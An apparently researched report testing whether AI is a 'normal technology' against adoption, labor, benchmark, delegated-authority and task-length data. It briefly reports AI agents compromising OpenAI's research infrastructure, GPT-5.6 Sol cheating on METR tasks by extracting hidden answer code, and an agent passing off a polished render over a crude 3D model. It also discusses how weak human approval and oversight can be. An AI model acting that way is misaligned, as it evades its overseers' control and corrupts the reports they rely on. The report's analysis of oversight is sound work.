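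The McKinsey survey offers some support for this. Thirty-two percent of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying a software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. The share of large companies scaling up agents in at least one function also rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but the share of smaller organizations doing so stayed at 22%. If agents were removing obstacles in general, small firms should have gained a lot, since they have the fewest programmers and consultants to do such work. The reply is also stronger for technical obstacles than for legal and institutional ones, because agents can't grant themselves a medical license, accept legal liability or change a law.

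### What would be abnormal?

Another billion chatbot users would fit both views. The view that AI is a normal technology would be much harder to defend if most firms reorganized their core work within months of a new model's release, including in sectors where errors can do serious harm, such as hospitals, banks and courts. Those sectors have the strongest reasons to wait, so fast change there would mean the usual obstacles were no longer slowing adoption. A jump in the share of work hours spent using AI from 6% to 30% in a single year would also be a clear break, though this measure would miss work that agents do unaided.

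No data show this pattern. In the latest Census survey, 25.3% of businesses in health care and social assistance used AI, almost the same share as in the whole economy, and that includes harmless uses such as writing advertisements. Use is rarer closer to patients. Equitable Growth reports that 10.4% of licensed practical nurses and 16.8% of medical secretaries use AI. A common measure of exposure to AI had predicted 61% for medical secretaries. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which the share of doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. That survey predates today's much stronger models.

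McKinsey's high performers come closest to the abnormal pattern, since the share of them redesigning workflows rose by almost 20 points in a year. But the group consists of 92 respondents, selected because they had already benefited from AI, and its share of the whole sample hasn't grown since 2025. The Census Bureau could provide a better test by regularly asking firms whether they have reorganized around AI. Its core question covers only whether they use AI, so the headline figure wouldn't change if many existing users suddenly reorganized.

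## How much work do AI agents do, and what has happened to jobs?

Surveys of AI users miss the work that agents finish on their own, so researchers have to examine the work itself to estimate how much of it AI does or could do. The best agents can now complete about a fifth of a varied set of freelance projects to a professional standard. In US payroll data, employment has fallen for young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, but not for workers overall.

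### Four ways to measure AI's share of labor

"AI does 10% of the work" could mean that AI does 10% of tasks, does work that would have taken people 10% of their hours, replaces work worth 10% of wages, or has taken over 10% of jobs. These measures can give very different percentages for the same facts.

Suppose a law office has two assistants who earn $25 an hour and two lawyers who earn $100 an hour. Each works 40 hours a week, and together they do 200 tasks in that time. An AI agent then takes on 160 of those tasks, all short ones such as scheduling and filling in forms, each of which used to take an assistant 15 minutes.

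| Measure | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 160 of 200 | 80% |
| Hours humans would have needed | 40 of 160 | 25% |
| Wages | $1,000 of $10,000 | 10% |
| Whole jobs | 0 of 4 | 0% |

The last figure could jump to 25% without the agent doing any more work. The agent saves 40 hours a week, which is one assistant's job, so if an assistant leaves, the office doesn't need to hire another. Employment may therefore fall only as people leave.

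Counting hours can also exaggerate AI's importance. If the agent spent the same week summarizing 10,000 old contracts, which would have taken a person 2,000 hours, its share of hours would rise from 25% to 94%, even though the office would never have paid anyone to do that work. The wage measure is the best guide to economic importance, as long as it covers only work that employers were paying for.

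### Whole projects: the Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to measure how often agents can complete paid work from start to finish. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes its 240 projects, which the researchers collected mostly by buying past work from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs and data analysis. Half took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

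An agent gets the client's brief and files. Three human graders then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded at 2.5% of projects, or six of them. Those six were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or only 1.2%, because they were cheaper than average. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at equal shares of the projects, but the ones Sonnet completed were worth about 50% more than Grok's.

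Scores have since risen fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. By late October, the leaderboard run by Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, a difference of one project out of 240. With so few projects, chance could move either score by about five percentage points, so the ranking means little. The rise from 2.5% is far too large to be due to chance.

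Some of that rise comes from better testing conditions. Agents originally had a budget of at most $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. In the July tests, Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticized its drafts. The new conditions give a more realistic picture of what agents can do, but they mean the trend reflects more than improvement in the models. An agent that used its whole $150 would save a client little on a typical $200 project.

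Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge. After calibration on older models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.25%. Anyone relying on the judge would have reported a score of about 18% before any AI model had earned one that high. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator. Its 3D model of the bathroom was crude, but a judge could notice this only by opening the 3D model.

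The human graders agree with one another 94% of the time, but agreement is easy when almost every project fails. Mazeika and colleagues expect the agreement rate to fall as AI's work gets more complex.

The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting months for results, so an agent could score 100% and still be unable to do many remote jobs. It also leaves out back-end software development, where agents are strong, so it could understate how much remote work they can do today.

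### Why other tests give much higher scores

GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, uses tasks that professionals in 44 occupations wrote based on their own work. Other experts compare a model's answer with a professional's without knowing which is which. In 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professional 47% of the time, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5%. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the difference to the content and context of the tasks. A GDPval task comes with full instructions and usually calls for a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, which suits language models much better than an animated video does. By December 2025, OpenAI reported a GDPval score of about 71% for GPT-5.2.

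GDPval also depends on expert graders. OpenAI found that its automated grader agreed with experts roughly five percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another.

Newer tests show the same gap. The recruiting and data company Mercor runs APEX-Agents, which consists of multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page lists scores of up to 75.5%. Staff at the research organization Epoch AI gave models some of their own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models scored 65% on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). One model, Claude Fable 5.1, has been run on all three tests.

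| Test | Work | Claude Fable 5.1's score |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Tasks in banking, law and consulting | 68.6% |
| Epoch AI's test | One organization's regular tasks | 65% |
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects | 17.9% |

Epoch AI's score measures how much of a grading rubric the models satisfied, so partly correct work still earns credit. If an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each of a project's ten requirements, independently of the others, it will meet 90% of them on average but all ten only about 35% of the time. A client who needs all ten would reject most of its work.

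In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect that as AI improves on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, it will also become more useful in practice. But they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI could take over a whole profession. A lawyer, for example, also has to find out what the client wants, notice that a colleague's figures are wrong and remember last month's meeting.

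Most work has no benchmark to test it. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts 923 occupations, of which only 208 include a task with at least five benchmark questions. The benchmarks cover about 5% of all tasks. Mercor sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap, but even a generous count would leave too much work untested to estimate AI's share of all work from benchmark scores.

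### How people divide work with Claude

The Anthropic Economic Index measures what people use AI for. Anthropic samples conversations with Claude, then uses Claude to match them to work tasks in a US government database and label them as "automation" or "augmentation". Having Claude translate a report counts as automation, while asking it to check a draft that the user then revises counts as augmentation. In September 2025, Anthropic counted about half of the conversations in its app as automation, compared with 77% of business use through its API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software.

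The Anthropic Economic Index reports shares of conversations, not the share of an occupation's work that AI does. If 2% of conversations are about bookkeeping, Claude could be doing a tiny or a large part of the world's bookkeeping. The index also covers only one company's customers, and its labels don't show whether anyone used the answer. Comparisons between releases can mislead too, because the March 2025 release covered only the app, while later ones also include the API. A rise in automation would be more informative if it happened among the same customers doing the same kinds of work. Even then, it would show that customers were handing more tasks to AI, not that they were letting it act on the results without approval.

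### Young workers in the United States

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They rank occupations by AI exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could help with.

From November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%.

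The gap comes from reduced hiring. Young people in exposed jobs have not become more likely to leave or lose them, and differences in base pay are small. The law office would show the same pattern if it stopped hiring replacements for assistants who leave.

The best evidence that AI is responsible for the fall in young people's employment comes from the Anthropic Economic Index. Their employment fell most in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. There was no similar decline in occupations where people mostly use it to augment their own work, and employment of workers over 40 tended to grow faster there. Rising interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern.

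Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several other explanations for the gap and do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. The table compares the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, using data from firms with records since 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Scope for working from home | 15 points |
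| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points (not statistically significant) |

Adjusting for education matters most, but the reason is unclear. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case AI is less to blame. Or AI may be best at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to their first job, so adjusting for education would remove part of AI's own effect.

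The pandemic also distorted the starting point, because exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020. They gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed occupations and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the 2020 gain, and the other 17 came after November 2022, when exposed occupations were already back to their usual position.

A bigger problem is that national data show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. ADP's sample includes few very small firms and overrepresents exposed occupations. The 19% figure is good evidence about the firms in that sample, but weaker evidence about the country until later national data show the same widening.

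Even at face value, the effect on total employment is small. Workers aged 22–25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them were in exposed jobs. If AI caused the entire 21% gap, it would account for at most 1.2% of the sample's jobs (0.10 × 0.57 × 21%) over three and a half years.

Other studies of the United States and Britain, cited by Stanford's economic policy institute SIEPR, also find weaker hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI. But they find that it began in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect.

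### When would job losses show a break?

Earlier technologies also destroyed jobs on a large scale. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and about 2% a century later. Telephone operators are a closer parallel to today's young office workers. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied what happened when AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switching, one city at a time, mostly between 1920 and 1940. The number of young operators in a city quickly fell by more than half. Women who had already been operators did worse afterward, but young women who entered the job market after the change were about as likely to find work as those before them, because secretarial and restaurant jobs were growing.

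A break from normal technology dynamics would therefore require employment to fall across many occupations at once while output kept rising, without new tasks absorbing the displaced workers. Losing one whole occupation would not be enough. A recession also destroys jobs in many occupations, but output falls. When ordinary automation raises output, displaced workers eventually find other work.

The dispute is mainly about whether new tasks will still create work for people. Mazeika and colleagues point out that an electronic calculator could replace people who did sums for a living but could not learn the jobs they moved to. An AI that could do all of today's remote work could probably learn new kinds of remote work too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep a growing set of jobs specifying what AI should do and supervising it. If so, AI doing more would itself create new tasks for people.

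So far there is some sign of new tasks. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and take more hours than other projects. Both companies benefit from that conclusion, and bigger projects in one part of a market don't show that displaced freelancers are getting that work.

By a rough calculation from the ADP data, the decline in exposed jobs cut total employment among workers aged 22–25 by about 6 percentage points, and growth in other jobs added back about 4. The less exposed occupations might have grown anyway, so this doesn't prove that they absorbed displaced workers. But the age group as a whole lost only about 2% of its jobs, while employment of workers aged 35–49 in exposed occupations grew by about 10%. A break from normal technology dynamics would look more like employment falling at every age,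 with no growth elsewhere to offset it.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers to measure AI's performance on text-based job tasks. It found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. If this pattern continues, many occupations could come under pressure together, and AI is less likely to eliminate one profession at a time. The findings don't show how quickly employers will act on what AI can do.

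Labor force participation, the share of adults who have or want a job, is a simple overall check. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expect it to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 if AI progress is rapid, and attribute only about half of that fall to AI. A larger or faster fall would be hard to explain by aging alone, but it would count as a break from normal technology dynamics only if output kept growing. If hours worked fell by 3% in a year while output grew by 5%, labor productivity would rise by about 8%, which would stand out in a single year of national data.

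## How much authority to decide and act has been given to AI?

An AI agent can do most of the work on a project while people make all the important decisions. As of late 2026, companies let agents take many small actions without asking, especially in software, but people still seem to make most of the large decisions. AI taking over those large decisions would be a stronger sign of a break from normal technology dynamics than any increase in the amount of work it does, because a process that needs human approval can't run much faster than people can approve things.

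### Ability, work and authority

Delegated authority means the decisions and actions an AI system may take without prior human approval. A system doesn't need much ability to have it. A thermostat runs a furnace all winter without anyone approving each change, while a model that diagnoses illnesses well may have no authority to prescribe a drug.

Authority also differs from the volume of work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work in mid-August, but people still set the research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. This would be true even if agents did all the planning, because a decision to cancel a project takes a few words, while the code for it takes many thousands.

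Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures who makes the decisions in sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. An AI classifier attributed each meaningful decision in about 400,000 sessions to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude's share across all use is probably higher, because the study covered only sessions in which a person took part, and much of the activity on Claude Code happens without one.

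A simple scale helps to compare such cases.

| Level | What the AI does | What a person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Recommends something | Decides and acts | A chatbot recommends a refund and a clerk issues it |
| Action with approval | Prepares an action and waits | Approves or rejects it | An agent fills in the refund form and a clerk clicks "approve" |
| Action without review | Acts at once | Sets limits, watches or checks afterward | An agent issues any refund under $50 |

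Authority counts as delegated only when the AI acts without review. One agent can have different levels of authority for different actions. For example, it may issue small refunds on its own but need approval for a $5,000 refund.

### Weighing decisions by their stakes

Most published figures count every action equally, which can hide where the authority lies. An alternative is to weight each decision by the harm a mistake could do:

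delegated share = stakes of decisions AI makes without approval ÷ stakes of all decisions

Suppose an AI company makes 1,000 decisions in a week, and a mistake in a routine code edit has a weight of 1.

| Decision | Number | Weight of each | Total stakes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit code in a private copy | 900 | 1 | 900 | AI |
| Add a change to the live product | 90 | 100 | 9,000 | A person |
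| Change who can see customer data | 9 | 1,000 | 9,000 | A person |
| Start a large training run | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | A person |

AI makes 90% of the decisions without approval, but its delegated share is only 0.8% (900 ÷ 118,900). If the company also let AI change the live product, AI would make 99% of the decisions without approval, and its delegated share would be about 8%. If the company instead handed over only the training run, the percentage of decisions made without approval would rise only from 90.0% to 90.1%, but the delegated share would rise to 85%.

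Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI could do almost all of a company's research while progress still depends on people for one thing, such as setting the overall direction. Automating that last step could speed up progress dramatically but might show up as only a small change in the statistics.

The weights in the example are guesses, and the result depends on them. If the training run had a weight of 10,000, AI's delegated share would start at 3% and rise to 38% when the company handed the run over. Companies could avoid arguing about weights by reporting the automatic share separately for each kind of decision.

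### Code that AI both writes and reviews

Programmers usually submit a change to shared software as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it takes effect. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, told 80,000 Hours that she would like to know what fraction of an AI company's pull requests are both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI. Mogensen and Stockton contrast this in *Beyond benchmarks* with the share of code that AI writes, which chief executives often quote. If AI writes 900 of 1,000 pull requests and mostly reviews 300 of those, the executives' figure is 90% and Cotra's is 30%.

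Cotra's measure matters because review limits speed. If a team can check 50 changes a day and its agents write 500, the other 450 wait in a queue. Hale (2026) reports in *AI agents are great at writing new code* that review is becoming the next bottleneck as AI speeds up code production. A company in this position can hire more reviewers, check less carefully or let AI do the checking. Cotra argues that AI progress can become extremely fast only if AI does most of the management, approval and review.

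The companies have the data in their code-review records, but they also have commercial reasons to keep it private. Even if they published it, the measure could mislead. A company that requires an employee to click "approve" on every change would score near zero even if nobody read the code. Another could score high by letting AI review thousands of spelling corrections. The measure also covers only how software gets written, not who decided to write it.

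### Permission lists and surveys of major decisions

Chan and colleagues propose two measures that come closer to the large decisions. One is a permission list, in which a company states how much human review AI needs for actions such as changing live code, starting a training run, deploying a model or opening sensitive data. Companies already have to settle these questions when they set up agents, so writing the answers down would be fairly easy. The list would also show when permissions changed, such as the day a company first let AI start a training run alone.

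Written rules may not match practice, because managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. A broad category can also cover very different permissions, since "may modify code" could refer to a test program or to the system that trains the next model. A longer list of permitted actions does not always mean more danger, because a company might reasonably give more freedom to a system that rarely makes mistakes.

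A permission list also leaves out authority that agents take without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions.

The other proposal is a survey that staff would fill in whenever they make a high-stakes decision, such as launching a training run, dividing computing power among teams or releasing a model. They would report whether AI had suggested the options, supplied the analysis, pointed out risks that changed the decision, or made recommendations that people adopted without significant changes. They would also rate how crucial the AI was and describe how they supervised it. Companies could add these questions to the sign-off forms they already use.

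This survey could detect a manager who formally makes every decision but always does what the AI recommends, which a permission list would miss. The answers would be subjective, though, and staff might play down AI's role to protect their reputations. If staff adopted most of the AI's recommendations, that could mean the advice was good or that nobody was checking it. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest reading the survey alongside a count of defects in AI-generated work. If adoption and defects rose together, that would be a reason for serious concern. Chan and colleagues consider the survey commercially sensitive and suggest that companies report the results to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

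### How long do agents run on their own?

Data on how people use agents are easier to get. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how long Claude Code works before it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median run lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

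The increase was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. If so, authority lagged behind ability, as the normal-technology view would predict.

Run length is an imperfect measure of authority. If a model works twice as fast, it finishes the same job in half the time, even though users have given up no less control. A long run may also be harmless if the agent can only change a private copy of the code. Anthropic has the fullest records for its own product, but outsiders can collect some too. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* measures run length from customers' Claude Code activity logs and combines those logs with data from GitHub, where programmers share and review code.

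Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved less often in complex tasks (67% of actions) than in the simplest ones (87%), perhaps because approving each of many steps is impractical. These averages do not show whether a person approved the irreversible actions, which matter most when actions are weighted by their stakes. Claude classified the actions and could not see any human review that took place later in the customer's own systems.

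### What is an approval worth?

Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action by default. In Anthropic's February data, newer users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its runs compared with 5% for new users. Many had apparently switched from approving each step to watching for problems.

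The approvals that users gave up may have provided little protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to act, though they rejected 39% of Claude's plans. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment to test whether people would notice a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the rate was about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

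The testers were working on an artificial project, so they may have been less careful than with their own code. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them. Figures for actions with a "human in the loop" can therefore greatly overstate how much control people have. In the earlier example, if staff approved changes to the live product without reading them, AI's effective share of authority would be 8% rather than 0.8%.

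This is also a problem for rules that require human approval. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan, Cundy et al., 2025) notes that an international group of scientists has called for a ban on AI improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance, but that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. The check is also the default inside Anthropic, and the health company Garner Health has adopted it for all 550 employees.

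The share of actions that agents take without human approval must have risen sharply as a result, but a new default is weak evidence that users trust AI more. The change also mainly affects small steps. At Adobe and Nuro, which also use the automated check, engineers still review the finished pull requests. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Driverless taxis

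Governments control delegation much more tightly when AI drives a car. California issues separate permits for testing cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and offering rides to the public. A company's permits are therefore a public record of what its cars are allowed to do. They measure authority better than the number of rides does, because doubling a fleet on the same streets adds rides without giving the cars any new kind of decision to make.

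Regulators can also take authority back. In August 2023 California let two companies, Cruise and Waymo, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. In October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars dragged an injured pedestrian. General Motors, which owned Cruise, later closed the taxi business.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compares four companies developing self-driving cars and finds that the safer ones were more successful. Waymo, the most cautious, leads on safety, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after taking a lax approach. Tesla, which critics accuse of using its customers as testers, faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped cause these failures. Four companies are too few to prove this, but the comparison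 shows that a company can lose its market by handing control to AI too early.

Software has no equivalent of a driving permit. Waymo needed years of supervised testing and the state's consent before its cars could carry paying passengers without a human driver. Anthropic announced its new default for Claude Code one week before it took effect. A typical Claude Code action has much lower stakes than driving, but no outside body had to agree with that assessment before the default changed.

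### Will people keep control?

On the normal-technology view, people will stay in control of AI through jobs specifying and supervising its work. Narayanan predicts in his World Bank slides that most tasks will eventually be of this kind. Factory workers moved in a similar way from manual labor to monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and checking quality.

People can keep control of AI without approving every action. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such approval an extreme form of oversight, which usually either leads the person to approve actions without scrutiny or loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. They expect market forces to be the main reason people stay in control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business.

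Others expect competition to have the opposite effect. Among Anthropic's business customers, users of the automated check complete about 25% more pull requests. Some of them may have been more productive to begin with, but a gap of that size would put pressure on any company that kept approving each step by hand. The same pressure could apply to larger decisions. Cotra points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely increasingly on AI for their safety work as well. Checking everything the AI does slows a company down, but if people check less, they may give AI enough power to take over.

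How much authority companies give AI depends partly on who is harmed by its mistakes. A driverless taxi crashes on a public street, and the company can lose its permit within weeks. A subtle flaw in an AI model might go unnoticed for months and mostly harm people outside the company. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies in many industries, including steamboats and mining, cut corners on safety when others bore the harm, until regulation stopped them.

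The two sides also need to agree on what would count as losing control. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan's view as allowing AI to make most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. The post objects that this change would go beyond even the Industrial Revolution. If the normal-technology view can accommodate it, no amount of delegation would count as evidence against that view.

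With that caveat, these readings would favor one side or the other.

| Measure | Favors normal technology | Favors a discontinuous transition |
|---|---|---|
| Permission lists at AI companies | Agents gain routine, reversible actions, and people keep the rest | Agents may start large training runs or deploy models without approval |
| Staff time | People spend more hours specifying and checking AI's work | People spend fewer hours checking as agents do more |
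| Response to a serious accident | Companies or regulators withdraw authority until they have fixed the fault | Companies soon restore it unchanged because their rivals haven't stopped |
| High-risk sectors | Authority widens over years of testing | Authority widens within months of a new model's release |

The best data concern routine actions in software, where the growth of automatic approval is consistent both with AI being a normal technology and with it departing from that pattern. Evidence on the other measures is limited. After its agents' misconduct in July, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and resumed under stricter controls, which is closer to what we would expect of a normal technology. But that was one company's choice, and no regulator had to approve the restart.

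## Do benchmark scores and task lengths show a break?

AI systems began to improve faster in 2024, at least in mathematics and programming. The best models have stayed close to that steeper trend since, with no clear sign of a second acceleration by September 2026. But many tests, including the one people cite most often as evidence of a break, have become too easy for the best models.

### How METR measures task length

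METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. The *AI 2027* group has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR starts with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays professionals to finish the task as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for times of one and four hours is two hours. An AI agent then gets six attempts at every task. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that describes how the agent's chance of success falls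 as tasks get longer:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls. Suppose *h* is two hours and *β* is 1.

| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes.

A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. Doing 1,000 one-hour math problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or agents could split them up. The professionals used for comparison are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

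### From seven months to about four

METR originally found that the longest 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026, it expanded the test from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend (METR, 2026).

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
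| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time is shorter in the later periods, which suggests that growth has sped up. But the figures for the period since 2024 depend on fewer than a dozen record-setting models, and METR gives no margin of error for them. By October 2026, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. At that rate, horizons would grow about sevenfold a year, with a range of fivefold to elevenfold across the interval.

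Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. That was already about half the median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### Why the chart has stopped working

METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the 12-hour horizon had kept doubling every 196 days, the best models would have reached about 35 hours by early December, or about 61 hours if it had doubled every 129 days. Both figures are far above the limit, so the chart can't show which trend the newest models are on, or whether progress is now faster than both.

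The revised test has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR measured human times for five of them, and the other 26 times are estimates.

Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

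| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The lowest and highest differ by more than four doublings, or about 19 months of progress at the recent rate. Other test results led METR to believe the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors.

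### What would count as a break?

If horizons double at a constant rate, they form a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A break would be a lasting change in that line's slope. One model far above the line isn't enough to show a break, because the estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimates a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The choice of tasks alone could therefore make a model look four or five months ahead of or behind its true position.

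Changing the test can also change the measured trend. When METR revised its tasks, its task-length estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The revision was the main reason the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the models had not changed.

The software that connects a model to a test can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. Every leading model scored below 1% when the test launched, so the improvement is large with either setup.

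According to the methods notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic looks for acceleration by dividing the slope of the trend after a chosen model by the slope before it. A ratio above 1 suggests that progress has sped up, but scatter alone will often produce one if the analyst chooses the model after seeing the data.

The method in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is less vulnerable to this problem. The paper fits eight kinds of curve to early data, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, and compares how well they predict the next six months. A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, but it will predict badly if its bends only matched noise.

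Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it tested: METR's time horizons, a mathematics index and a general capability index. The best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The test found no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed an acceleration.

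### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The general index that Epoch AI tested, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines scores from many benchmarks. Researchers can use it to follow progress after individual tests become too easy. Epoch AI's mathematics index uses a standard formula for putting models and questions on one scale:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a* × (ability − difficulty)))

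Here *a* is how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates ability and difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A model can therefore get a score without taking every test, as long as its tests overlap with those of other models.

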